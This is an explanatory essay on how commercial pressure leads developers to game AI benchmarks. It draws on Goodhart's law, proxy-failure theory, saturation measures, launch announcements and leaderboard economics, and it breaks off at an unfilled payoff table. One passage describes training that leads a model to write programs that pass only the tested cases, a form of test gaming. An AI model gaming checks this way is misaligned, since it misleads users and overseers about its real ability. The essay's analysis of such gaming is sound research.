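# Gaming of AI capability benchmarks under commercial pressure, and whether testing several attributes reduces it

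## Benchmarks, scores and Goodhart's law

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring a system's answers or actions. Researchers run different systems on the same tasks and take a higher score as a sign of a more capable system. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, trace the word "benchmark" to the groove that land surveyors cut to support a levelling rod, which gave them a fixed point for measuring other heights.

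Benchmarks have influenced the direction of AI research for decades. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), a 1987 speech benchmark from DARPA, the US military's research agency, showed that the AI of the day did no better than plain statistical methods, and this result helped cause a long slump in funding. A neural network's win on the image benchmark ImageNet in 2012 started the revival. Companies now quote benchmark scores when they launch a model, and regulators have begun to rely on them too. Eriksson and colleagues expect benchmarks to be central to deciding which general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" under the European Union's AI Act. Important decisions can therefore depend on scores, even though few readers know how those scores were produced.

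### One benchmark from start to finish

Humanity's Last Exam is a useful example because its organizers documented how they built it and evaluators still use a version of it. The organizers wanted to measure broad academic ability at the level of human experts. Nobody can measure that directly, so they needed a proxy, a measurable quantity to use in its place. They chose closed-ended questions, which have a definite answer that a grader can check.

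Contributors to *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) had to try each question on the leading language models of the time before submitting it, and the organizers rejected any question that the models got right. Graduate-level reviewers gave a first round of comments on the rest. The organizers and expert reviewers then chose the final 2,500 questions, which cover dozens of subjects.

The first models to take the exam scored badly, partly because the organizers had kept only questions that the models of the day failed. The models were also badly calibrated, giving wrong answers with high confidence. The best models later gained 30 percentage points in a single year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

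Grading and ranking often fall to someone other than the benchmark's makers. One such evaluator is Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers (the companies and groups that build and train them). Artificial Analysis (2026), in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*, replaced the original exam in October with a refined version of 1,000 questions called HLE-Diamond. Each model gets one try at each question, without tools. A separate language model compares the answer with the reference answer and marks it right or wrong. The score is simply the share of right answers:

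score = correct answers ÷ questions

Artificial Analysis then combines this score with results from eight other benchmarks in a composite index, a single number that it computes as a weighted average:

index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₉s₉

Each s is the result on one benchmark and each w is that benchmark's weight. The weights add up to 1, and HLE-Diamond's is 10%. When the company launched this version of the index, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57. A model that got 100 more HLE-Diamond questions right would gain ten percentage points on that benchmark and one point on the index, which was the gap between first and second place.

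*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes any benchmark as a chain in which designers pick a phenomenon, represent it with a task and score the task with a metric, and somebody then uses the score to support a claim. Claims tend to become broader along the way. *Humanity's Last Exam* makes the fairly modest claim that high scores would suggest expert-level ability on closed-ended academic questions. A reader who sees the same result as part of an "Intelligence Index" may well draw a broader conclusion about the model's abilities.

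### Where a score can move

The developer controls most of what happens to a model before it is tested. In training, the developer's software adjusts the billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts a huge body of text well. If that text contains test questions or answers, a problem researchers call contamination, the model may be able to score by recall. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, and the developer can choose ones that resemble a benchmark's questions.

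In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A developer who builds tasks and graders that resemble a benchmark's can therefore expect the model's score on that benchmark to rise.

A score also depends on the harness, meaning the software, prompts and tools used to run the model on the test. This matters most for agents, systems that act over many steps. On AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, Artificial Analysis allows each model up to 500 turns per task and a tool for running code, but no internet access. With fewer turns or a different tool, the same model could easily get a different score.

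Developers also use all these methods to make models more useful, so using them is not suspect in itself. It becomes gaming when the methods raise the score more than they raise the capability people take the score to measure.

### Whether a test measures what it should

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports claims about what the test is meant to measure. The term comes from psychological testing, where researchers face the same difficulty in measuring traits such as personality. A test can lack construct validity even if nobody cheats. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A good score on that exam is a poor guide to how a model would handle larger numbers.

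*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out two checks. Convergent validity requires scores on tests of the same ability to rise and fall together. Discriminant validity requires those scores to correlate more closely with each other than with scores on tests of something else. If models' scores on two mathematics benchmarks correlated no more closely with each other than with their scores on a geography quiz, it would be hard to argue that the two benchmarks measured mathematics rather than a general aptitude for benchmarks. Likewise, if all the scores in an evaluation always move together, they carry little more information than one score.

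*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tests models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts are grouped into families of four similar ones. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on single tries, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a prompt.

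Much of that drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four tries in a row right only about 89% of the time. The single-try figure was accurate, and it was good evidence that the models can do these tasks but much weaker evidence that a user can rely on them to do so. A reader who sees "97%" could easily take it as evidence of either.

Many language-model benchmarks are published without evidence that they measure the capability they claim to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced such benchmarks, all from conferences up to 2024. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of this property, called construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Practice may have improved since then. Weak validity matters for gaming because the more loosely a score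 is tied to a capability, the easier it is for a developer to raise the score without improving the capability.

### When the top scores bunch together

Over time, benchmarks also become less able to distinguish between the best systems. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top systems' scores are no longer statistically distinguishable and are close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores cluster well below that maximum, they call it stagnation, which a new generation of models may end.

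To put a number on saturation, Akhtar and colleagues take the gap between the best score and the fifth best, and divide it by the gap's standard error, which is roughly the amount by which chance alone would move it. Calling the result R, they compute

S = exp(−R²)

S ranges from 0 to 1 and approaches 1 as the gap becomes negligible relative to the noise. A value of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation in the paper, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks studied reached that level.

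GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of 198 science questions on which experts with PhDs get 65%. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra at the top with 96.3% and 96.1%, at two settings, followed by Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash with 95.3%. One percentage point is about two questions, and the standard error of the gap between two such scores is about two points. With the first and third scores, the formula gives an S of about 0.78. Akhtar and colleagues more cautiously treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n, which raises S to about 0.98. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond from its index in September 2026 because it was saturated.

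If the test was valid, saturation may mean that the systems have mastered the task. But people keep ranking systems after the differences between their scores have become smaller than the noise. When two questions separate first place from third, any small advantage can decide the order, however the developer gained it.

### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

The suspicion that measures become unreliable under pressure predates AI benchmarks, and its best-known form, Goodhart's law, comes from central banking. In the early 1970s, central banks began trying to control inflation by targeting the money supply, which they thought they could manage. There are several ways to measure money, and each country tended to choose the one that had so far had the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975, many of those relationships had broken down.

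The economist Charles Goodhart writes in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973 and 1974 might have explained some of the damage, but that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the counts that countries had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he turned this into a law stating that any steady pattern in statistics "will tend to collapse" once somebody uses it for control. He meant it as a humorous, throwaway line with only limited evidence behind it. Manheim and Garrabrant point out in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) that people have since read it much more broadly.

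The best-known version of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), on the auditing of British universities, she wrote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less it separates one student from another, which is close to what benchmark researchers now call saturation.

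The American psychologist Donald Campbell arrived at a similar law in the 1970s by studying how governments evaluate social programmes. He argued that the more officials use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. One of his cases was a schools experiment in Texarkana that paid contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught pupils the answers to questions on the final test, and argued that a higher score on that test was the agreed goal. Most people thought this scandalous, but Campbell noted that people were still arguing about whether contractors could coach pupils on similar questions from other tests. AI developers face both issues today. When the test items themselves are in a model's training data, this is called contamination. Training a model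 on material like a benchmark's tasks, but not on the test items, is called training to the test task.

These three statements differ, though people often treat them as the same law. Goodhart's concerns a relationship between two quantities, which can break down without any dishonesty because people change their behaviour when a target gives them a reason to. Strathern's covers any measure and, taken literally, is too strong, because a measure that becomes a target may lose only part of its value. Goodhart's law is now usually read more mildly, to mean that a measure *tends* to lose its value once it becomes a target. Campbell's law is explicitly a matter of degree, with the damage growing as more depends on the measure. It also covers harm to the activity being measured, which in AI would mean developers putting work into test performance that could have gone into making systems more useful.

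Of the three, Campbell's seems to fit AI benchmarks best, because it links the damage to the stakes, and the stakes vary. It also raises the question of how much the customers, investment and attention that follow a high score distort the scores, which evidence can help to answer.

Measuring several attributes of a system, such as its accuracy, calibration, reliability and cost, might reduce gaming by avoiding reliance on a single number. Campbell wrote that many commentators, including himself, assumed that using several indicators, each known to be imperfect, would ease the problem. He also cited a 1956 essay whose author doubted this.

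## Proxy failure and how well AI benchmarks fit it

Goodhart wrote about central banks, Strathern about universities and Campbell about social programmes. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) argue that all three described the same process, which also occurs in markets, machine learning, animals and even single brains. They call it proxy failure, meaning that a proxy diverges from its goal to some degree, not that it becomes useless. Their article appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* with 20 commentaries, several of them critical, and a reply.

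The article opens in Hanoi in 1902, where French colonial officials feared bubonic plague and paid rat catchers for each dead rat. The catchers delivered more and more corpses, but the rats underground seemed as numerous as ever. When the heaps of bodies became a nuisance, the officials paid one cent for each tail instead and opened the scheme to the public. People then began to see live rats without tails in the city, and some residents had started to breed rats. When the officials ended the scheme, the breeders released their now worthless animals and the rat population surged.

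### Regulator, goal, agent and proxy

The article describes every case with the same four terms. A regulator is any part of a system that pursues a goal by giving feedback to others, so it need not be a government body. The goal is the state the feedback is meant to bring about. Agents are the people or things that receive the feedback. The proxy is an output or property of the agents that the regulator uses to approximate the goal. In Hanoi, the colonial government was the regulator, fewer rats was the goal, the residents were the agents and the rat tails were the proxy.

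John and colleagues make three claims about such systems:

- A regulator with a goal will typically use a proxy to pursue it.
- Feedback based on the proxy creates a pressure for proxy and goal to diverge.
- The two do diverge when nothing in the system counteracts that pressure.

The case for the first claim is that regulators can observe and foresee only so much, yet have to choose. The officials could not run a continuous census of rats, and a census would not have told them whom to pay. They also could not foresee everything people might do for a cent. Choosing consistently among options also means ranking them on a single scale, even if the ranking draws on several measures. Someone buying access to an AI model is in much the same position, because they cannot observe capability directly or foresee every use, but still have to pick a model.

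The pressure in the second claim requires that the feedback matters to the agents and that they can produce the proxy without serving the goal. Killing rats produced tails and reduced the number of rats, but breeding them produced tails without reducing that number. Blocking up the sewers might have reduced the number of rats, but nobody would have been paid for it. Once people are paid for tails, they shift their effort towards the cheapest source of them.

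AI developers have a similar range of options. Better reasoning raises both a model's scores and its usefulness, while training on leaked test questions raises only the scores. Making the model faster helps users but doesn't change most scores, so a developer whose success depends on scores has a reason to put less work into speed. John and colleagues suspect that more complex systems contain more ways to raise the proxy without advancing the goal, though they say nobody has yet tested this rigorously.

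Proxy failure doesn't require anyone to intend to cheat. Many female birds prefer redder males, and biologists often take the red pigment as a sign of fitness. In some species, males have evolved feather structures that make them look more colourful without extra pigment, because selection favoured colourful males whether or not the colour came from pigment. Training an AI model is similar in that it strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, regardless of why it did. An inflated benchmark score is therefore weak evidence of bad faith.

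### What holds a proxy to its goal

Some proxies, which biologists call index signals, are hard to fake because the goal itself produces them. A computer-checked proof of an unsolved theorem is close to one, since there is hardly any way to produce it without proving the theorem. A correct answer to a multiple-choice question is much easier to get without the ability being tested.

Pressure on the regulator can also limit how far a proxy drifts from the goal. Suppose a sales department judges its staff by the number of calls they make. Staff may keep their calls short, and sales may fall. Managers then have a reason to change the measure, because the company may go bankrupt if they never do. John and colleagues call this a proxy cascade, in which competition at the top limits drift in the measures lower down. Buyers of AI models face a milder form of this pressure. If they keep choosing models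 by a misleading score, they waste money and should eventually look for better evidence. This works only if they can tell that a model was a poor choice, which may be difficult in the tasks where they most need help.

Economists have studied another safeguard, which is to make less depend on the measure. In their models, an employer whose staff can distort a performance measure does best to tie less of their pay to it, which helps explain why so many firms pay fixed wages. In the AI market, however, no single party sets the strength of the incentive, because it comes from the separate decisions of many buyers and investors.

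Where only relative performance counts, the result may be inflation, in which everyone produces more of the proxy, the regulator demands more, and the ranking may remain informative. But it is hard for one competitor to stop while the others continue. Princeton University tried to curb grade inflation and no other university followed. Students began to rank Princeton lower, and it eventually gave up the policy. A developer that refused to game benchmarks while its rivals continued might similarly fall in the rankings and give up.

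John and colleagues also describe a "proxy treadmill", in which agents find new ways to produce the proxy and regulators respond by raising or changing their requirements. The steady replacement of old benchmarks with harder ones only partly fits this pattern, since evaluators also have to replace benchmarks that models have mastered without gaming.

### Two layers of selection

In AI the four roles appear twice. Buyers and investors select among developers, and training selects among the behaviours that a model could have.

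| Role | Hanoi | Market for AI models | Training of a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Colonial government | Buyers and investors | Developer, through its training software |
| Goal | Fewer rats | Useful systems | High benchmark scores, useful behaviour or both |
| Agents | Residents | Developers | Possible behaviours of the model |
| Proxy | Rat tails | Benchmark scores | Marks from the graders in training |

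John and colleagues use "agent" for anything that feedback can strengthen or weaken, including a behaviour. Their list of cases includes AI systems in which the agents are candidate strategies and the proxy is the objective function, the quantity that training is meant to maximize.

The two layers are connected because one layer's proxy tends to become the goal of the layer below. Buyers use benchmark scores as a proxy for usefulness, so developers aim for high scores. Developers then build training tasks and graders as a proxy for what the benchmarks will reward. Behaviour can drift away from usefulness at either step.

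A buyer may want working software, but a coding benchmark checks only whether a model's programs pass a set of tests. If the developer trains the model on tasks with similar tests, the model may learn to write programs that handle the tested cases and little else. The developer has a commercial reason to correct this habit if it lowers the benchmark score. But if the benchmark's tests are as limited as those in training, the habit may raise the score, and the developer loses that reason. The cascade can therefore pass down only as much discipline as buyers impose on developers. Developers have a reason to fix every fault that spoils the finished work when buyers judge models by that work, but only the faults that lower scores when buyers judge by scores.

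### Whose goal, and what counts as failure

The regulator is the part of the theory that fits AI benchmarks least well. The Hanoi government had one fairly clear goal, but a market does not. A hospital may want an AI model that rarely makes mistakes, a programmer may want a fast one, and an investor wants the company to grow. John and colleagues still count markets as regulators, whose goals may be social agreements that change over time. That is a reasonable description, but it makes failure hard to measure, because nobody can calculate how far a score has drifted from an unspecified goal. It seems safer to ask whether a score has become a worse guide for a particular user and purpose.

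Whether a proxy is accurate can depend on who is using it. The ecologist Peter Nonacs made this point in a commentary about peacocks. He argued that a peahen's evolutionary goal is to have many grandchildren, and that a mate's large tail is an accurate proxy for this because sons with large tails attract more mates. The tail may seem a bad proxy if her goal is taken to be healthy offspring, since large tails make peacocks less healthy. Similarly, a gamed benchmark score could help an investor predict which company will win customers, provided that customers follow the scores, but it would still be a poor guide for the customers. John and colleagues accepted Nonacs' reading and replied that proxy failure always depends on which regulator, goal and agent one picks. They added that a population of peafowl without the contest over tails would waste less energy.

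It is also not immediately clear whether a proxy has failed when scores and usefulness both rise, as they have in AI. Suppose a new model scores 70 on a benchmark where its predecessor scored 50, but on a fresh test of the same ability, which nobody had prepared for, the new model would score 62 and the old one 50. This is partial proxy failure, because the new model is better but 8 of the 20 points it gained reflect something other than improved ability.

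How much score inflation matters depends on how people use the score. If every developer's score contains the same 8 extra points, the ranking is still right, and a buyer who only wants the best model loses nothing. But a government that applies a rule to all models scoring above 65 would be relying on inflated scores. If only one of two rival developers has the extra points, the ranking may be wrong too.

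AI benchmarks fit the general account of proxy failure better than they fit its most famous example, the Hanoi rat bounty, which is an extreme case. There, breeding rats directly harmed the goal of having fewer of them. Gaming a benchmark more often diverts effort or makes the score harder to interpret, while the models keep improving.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant give a more detailed account of how a proxy and a goal diverge, distinguishing four variants of Goodhart's law.

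In **regressional** proxy failure, the proxy is a mixture of the goal and some error, so its highest values tend to contain a lot of favourable error. If 30 models of similar ability take the same test, the top scorer was probably lucky with the questions.

In **extremal** failure, a relationship that holds over the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes. Suppose 3% of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong. A model with perfect knowledge would score about 97%, and up to that point higher scores go with greater knowledge. A model that scores 99% is matching some of the wrong answers, most likely because the benchmark's answers were in its training data.

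In **causal** proxy failure, somebody raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. For example, strong models may tend to state their answers in the form that an automatic grader expects. A team that notices this and trains a weak model to format its answers well will raise the model's score without increasing its knowledge. The team may sincerely believe it has made progress.

In **adversarial** proxy failure, an agent with its own aims exploits the regulator's choice of proxy. A clear example is a developer that knows which benchmark buyers read and trains its model on the questions.

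John and colleagues regard the regressional and extremal variants as mistakes of inference, in which the observer reads too much into a high value. In the causal and adversarial variants, someone's action changes the relationship between proxy and goal. They consider these two functionally equivalent because only the means of raising the proxy differ. The distinction still seems useful for benchmarks. If an evaluator publishes a warning about a quirk in the grader, a sincere team can use it to avoid fooling itself, but an opportunistic developer learns what to exploit.

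### The regressional case in numbers

Suppose that each model's score is the sum of its capability and an error:

score = capability + error

Measure all three from their averages, and assume that capability and error are independent and follow bell curves. The best estimate of a model's capability is then

expected capability = score × Vc ÷ (Vc + Ve)

where Vc is the variance of capability across models and Ve is the variance of the error. Variance is a measure of spread, the average squared distance from the mean.

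If both variances are 1, the fraction is 1/2, and a model that scores 4 above average has an expected capability 2 above average. If developers game the benchmark to different degrees and this raises the error variance to 3, the fraction falls to 1/4, and the same score implies an expected capability only 1 above average. Scores of 4 or more above average also become about ten times as common, rising from about one model in 430 to about one in 44.

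Expected differences in capability between models shrink in the same proportion. A 1-point lead in score implies an expected capability lead of 0.5 before the gaming and only 0.25 after it. A buyer still has good reason to pick the higher-scoring model, but should expect a smaller advantage from it.

The example's result depends on how gaming varies across developers. If all developers gamed by the same amount, the average score would rise but the variances would not change, so a model's distance from the average would mean the same as before. The result could also be worse than in the example, because developers of weaker models may have more reason to game, which would make the error larger where capability is lower. If the covariance between error and capability were −1 (a correlation of about −0.58 when the error variance is 3), the smaller error of more capable models would exactly offset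 their higher capability, and a score would carry no information about capability.

### Objections to a single theory

Jakob Kapeller and colleagues, who study the sociology of science, objected in their commentary that many proxies are poor measures from the start and never get worse. Scientific publishers earn profit margins of 20% to 40%, partly because researchers write and review papers for them without pay. So profit is a poor measure of what publishers contribute to science, even without a feedback loop.

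In their reply, John and colleagues accepted this and distinguished two kinds of proxy failure. In *open* proxy failure, the proxy is poor for reasons unrelated to anyone's pursuit of it. In *closed* proxy failure, the subject of their theory, the proxy gets worse because people or processes optimize for it. Relying more heavily on the proxy may help in the open case but tends to do damage in the closed one.

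AI benchmarks can suffer from both open and closed failures. Poor construct validity, as in the mathematics exam without calculators, is an open failure. Training a model on the exam's questions would add a closed one. Either failure could weaken the match between scores and usefulness, so a weak match alone does not show that developers gamed the benchmark. Better evidence would be that the match weakened after the benchmark became a target, or that it is weaker for models whose developers had more opportunity to prepare.

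Other critics thought that the article misidentified the source of the problem. The psychologist Bruce Burns argued that it lies in conflicting aims. Hospitals can give doctors a short set of yes-or-no questions for deciding how to treat heart attack patients. This rule of thumb is also a proxy, but it does not degrade with use, because doctors and hospitals both want the patients to live. Burns concluded that the solution may be to align goals better rather than to improve the proxy. John and colleagues agreed that regulators should build on common ground where it exists, but doubted that rules of thumb belong in a theory about quantities.

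Burns' point partly applies to AI, since many people at AI companies presumably want their models to be useful as well as highly ranked. That should restrain deliberate gaming, but it does not stop training from reinforcing behaviour that scores well, whether or not anyone wanted that behaviour.

José-Miguel Fernández-Dols, a social psychologist, blamed proxy failure on the goals themselves. He argued that no measure can capture an idea as abstract as justice, and that institutions last by keeping up an illusion that they are achieving it. John and colleagues thought this went too far, because an imperfect measure can still approximate a goal worth having. His objection seems stronger for benchmarks of "intelligence" than for benchmarks of fixing faults in Python programs.

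The philosopher Tuomas Pernu doubted that the theory was general enough. He wanted to replace its talk of goals and agents with control theory, the engineering study of systems that regulate one another. He also pointed out that one system's failure may be another's success. John and colleagues replied that a controller's target state is the same thing as a goal.

A more practical limitation, which they acknowledge, is that they have no formal model of the common mechanism, and they say it is unclear what one would look like. Their account gives good reasons to expect pressure on a benchmark that people reward, but nobody can use it to calculate how far the scores have moved.

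### Why competition creates targets

Oliver Braganza, who co-wrote the article, had already developed the argument specifically for competitive systems. His paper *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) argues that any proxy in such a system becomes a target for the competitors. The system needs a proxy because somebody has to rank the competitors with limited time and information. Journal editors, for example, would like to know whether other scientists can replicate a study, but they have to decide whether to publish it long before anyone can find out.

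Braganza adds that competitors may drift towards the proxy without meaning to, because winning practices tend to spread. Successful scientists train students in their methods, and successful companies attract imitators. He cites a model by Smaldino and McElreath in which research groups compete on how much they publish. Less rigorous methods take over, even though nobody in the model changes their methods in response to incentives. Something similar could happen in AI if developers copy the training methods behind a high-scoring model without knowing which parts made it more capable and which only raised its scores.

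People's own motives can slow proxy failure. In Braganza's computer simulation, competitors also care about the shared goal, which keeps their practices from becoming fully oriented towards the proxy. But competition can undermine their ability to act on that concern, a result he calls lock-in. Lock-in would explain why a measure can survive widespread dissatisfaction, as the journal impact factor has in science. It may also help explain why people who distrust benchmarks keep quoting them.

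However, the claim that *any* proxy becomes a target needs qualifying. Braganza defines the proxy as a summary of whatever makes competitors successful in a system, so competitors will pursue it almost by definition. A single benchmark is at most one part of that summary, along with price, reputation and customers' own experience of a model. The pressure on a benchmark should therefore vary with the stakes, as in Campbell's law, and one that no buyer or investor looks at should attract very little.

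## How benchmark scores become commercially valuable

Developers behave as though high benchmark scores are worth a lot of money. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing power to get a high score on one benchmark, ARC-AGI. They also write that benchmarks help companies attract customers and investors, but they take this claim from other papers and do not measure the effect. Most commercial pressure is towards higher scores, though a high score can occasionally be unwelcome, for example if it brings regulation.

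### Launch announcements

Developers now present new models mainly in press releases and blog posts, where they decide which scores to show. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) studied the main announcements for 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Four of the developers were Chinese and the rest American or European. The researchers recorded every benchmark mentioned but left out technical documents, because they wanted to know what developers advertised to the general public.

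Baack and colleagues found that announcements for 112 of the models highlighted at least one benchmark, and together they named 231 different ones. Most of the benchmarks (146, or 63.2%) were each mentioned by only one developer, and 89 appeared in just one release. The most popular, a set of competition mathematics problems called AIME 2025, featured in 46.8% of the announcements they analysed. The tenth most popular featured in 24.5%.

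During the year, tests of mathematics, coding and general reasoning also became less common in developers' announcements, while tests of agents became more common. Baack and colleagues had data from only one year, so they could not show how long a benchmark usually stays in use. Some of the 89 benchmarks that appeared once may simply have been new, since 28.1% of all the benchmarks came out in 2025.

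Developers often described the same benchmark differently. LiveCodeBench's creators call it a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the releases that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek and Mistral sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

Developers had also helped to create 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' results, and OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own. Criticism of a benchmark seemed to have little effect on whether developers cited it. In July 2025, the research organization FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the exam's mentions in announcements came after that report.

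Baack and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks in announcements work less as standard measurements than as "flexible narrative devices", which developers use to position themselves in the market. The evidence fits this but doesn't rule out more innocent explanations. The sample included models that generate images, audio or video, which would need some different benchmarks from a text model. The researchers also had no record of the scores developers left out, so they could not show that developers had hidden bad ones. The changing labels are harder to explain innocently, because developers present the same test as evidence of different strengths.

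A developer with hundreds of benchmarks to choose from has less need to inflate its score on any one of them. The pressure to game a benchmark is probably greatest for the few that appear in many announcements, because readers would notice a missing score.

### Journalists and buyers

Benchmark scores reach people who never read launch announcements through press coverage. Branford and Kraft (*The Benchmark Trap*, 2026) point out that journalists use leaderboards and benchmark scores to describe the state of AI, and cite a 2023 Forbes article on GPT-4's bar exam result. Baack and colleagues mention research that found news coverage of AI tends to follow industry sources and often takes their claims at face value, although a study of newspapers in three countries found less hype than that research did. None of this work measures whether such coverage brings in customers.

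*The Trust Paradox* (2026) reports interviews with eight computer science researchers about how they choose models. All eight distrusted leaderboard rankings but still used them as a rough guide to narrow their options. Colleagues' advice mattered more in the final choice. Getting onto a shortlist could still be worth a lot to a developer, because a buyer is unlikely to ask colleagues about a model they never considered. But the sample is small, and companies may buy differently.

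OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection, and its records show which models they buy. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open models, which anyone may download and run, cost about 90% less there than closed models with similar benchmark results, yet consistently handled less than 30% of the text. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that buyers often chose a closed model even when an open one was cheaper and scored higher. It estimated that switching to open models in those cases would have saved buyers $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025, but it extrapolated this from OpenRouter, which has just under 1% of that market.

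Scores and prices alone therefore can't explain what people buy. Nagle and Yue suggest that switching costs, brand trust or reluctance to use foreign models may play a part, but they could not separate these factors. Scores probably matter more for some uses than others. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers mostly used models close to the best available, while people who wanted translation or role-play mostly used models with much lower scores.

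Luck also tends to inflate the top score on a leaderboard, as in regressional proxy failure. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) advises firms to allow for this when they choose a model.

### Investors, and the missing causal evidence

*Do Benchmark Breakthroughs Actually Matter?* (2026), an anonymous analysis from Synopticon Research, comes closest to testing whether benchmark scores have commercial effects. It compares share prices and OpenRouter usage before and after each of 392 record scores, set on 46 benchmarks between February 2023 and March 2026.

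Google's shares did about 2.4% better on average than the wider market's movement would predict around the times it set benchmark records. Microsoft's shares, used as a stand-in for OpenAI's, did about 1.3% worse than predicted around OpenAI's records. The analysis marks both results as statistically significant, although its summary concludes that markets don't react to records. Anthropic's share of OpenRouter usage rose by an average of 49% after its records, while Google's rose by 4%, which could be chance.

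These figures are weak evidence. A model that breaks records on several benchmarks at once counts as several events, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The four records credited to Microsoft itself all have exactly the same share-price effect, as they would if they came from a single launch. A new model also usually arrives with marketing, new prices and business partnerships, as Synopticon Research acknowledges. It may also be better than the old one, which would give customers a reason to switch even if nobody had published a score.

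Chou, Chen and He found in *OpenAI's technological announcements* that AI-related shares in Taiwan outperformed those of similar companies around OpenAI's announcements. This is evidence that investors respond to AI news, but it does not isolate the effect of benchmark scores.

No published study appears to show that a benchmark score, by itself, changed a company's sales, prices or funding. A good test would need a score that changed while the model stayed the same. For example, an evaluator might correct a grading error that causes two models to swap places. If buyers then moved towards the new leader, the score would be the likely reason. Without such a study, the size of the commercial reward remains unknown. But developers decide whether to game a benchmark based on the reward they expect, so even a mistaken belief that scores bring in customers would create the incentive.

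### Leaderboards as businesses

Arena, formerly called LMArena and Chatbot Arena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and the site ranks models by these votes. Visitors choose their own tasks, so Arena isn't strictly a benchmark, but people quote its rankings much like benchmark scores. According to TechCrunch's *The leaderboard “you can’t game,” funded by the companies it ranks*, Arena influences "funding, launches, and PR cycles". This claim is plausible, but it is a journalist's judgement rather than a measurement.

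Arena's own income is much better documented. In September 2025 it began selling AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how its users judge models. Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (2026) reported that annualized revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026, though Arena's chief executive acknowledged that this income depends on usage and is not recurring. Reuters reported a valuation of $1.7 billion in January. By October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

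These sales show that developers will pay to learn how users rate their models, but not that a higher rank brings a developer more customers or that paying Arena brings a higher rank. When it took outside investment, LMArena promised to remain neutral. However, it earns money from the developers it ranks and could lose revenue by displeasing them.

Some people also bet directly on the rankings. Struct's *Will OpenAI have the top AI model at the end of March* describes a contract that paid out according to which company's model had the highest score on Arena's text leaderboard at noon Eastern time on March 31, 2026. A tie would go to the company whose name came first alphabetically.

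Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January* lists $29.0 million of trading on a similar market for January, including $7.5 million on whether the Chinese company Meituan would come first, which it did not. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* counts about $1.95 million across two betting venues for November's markets. Trading volume can include the same money several times, so less than these totals was at risk. The winnings go to traders, so a developer has little reason to game the ranking unless its own staff are betting.

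### Why a developer may game when it would rather not

Competition can push developers to game benchmarks even if none of them likes doing so. Eriksson and colleagues describe a culture in which AI research resembles a sport and researchers have more reason to publish a new model than to evaluate one carefully. Commercial incentives have also gained influence as research has moved into companies, whose share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021.

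Branford and Kraft analyse this culture using the philosopher Iris Marion Young's idea of structural injustice, which is harm that arises from many individually defensible actions. Developers who top a benchmark gain praise, downloads, citations and trust, so each can reasonably aim for the top. Together, though, they may neglect whatever the benchmarks leave out. For example, collecting training data about less represented regions costs money and does not raise a model's score on a benchmark of mainly Western knowledge. Branford and Kraft argue that this harms smaller research groups as well as users. Their argument is philosophical, and they do not measure how much work developers have diverted this way.

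A simple example can show how a developer's expectations about a rival affect its decision to game a benchmark. Suppose two developers, A and B, have equally good models and compete for customers worth 100. If both report honest scores or both game, they get 50 each. If only one games, it gets 70 and its rival gets 30.

Gaming costs 10 in staff time and computing. A developer that games alone also loses 15 in reputation, because its scores look suspicious beside its rival's honest ones. If both do it, neither stands out and neither loses any reputation. The payoffs are then:

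| | B is honest | B games |
|---|---|---|
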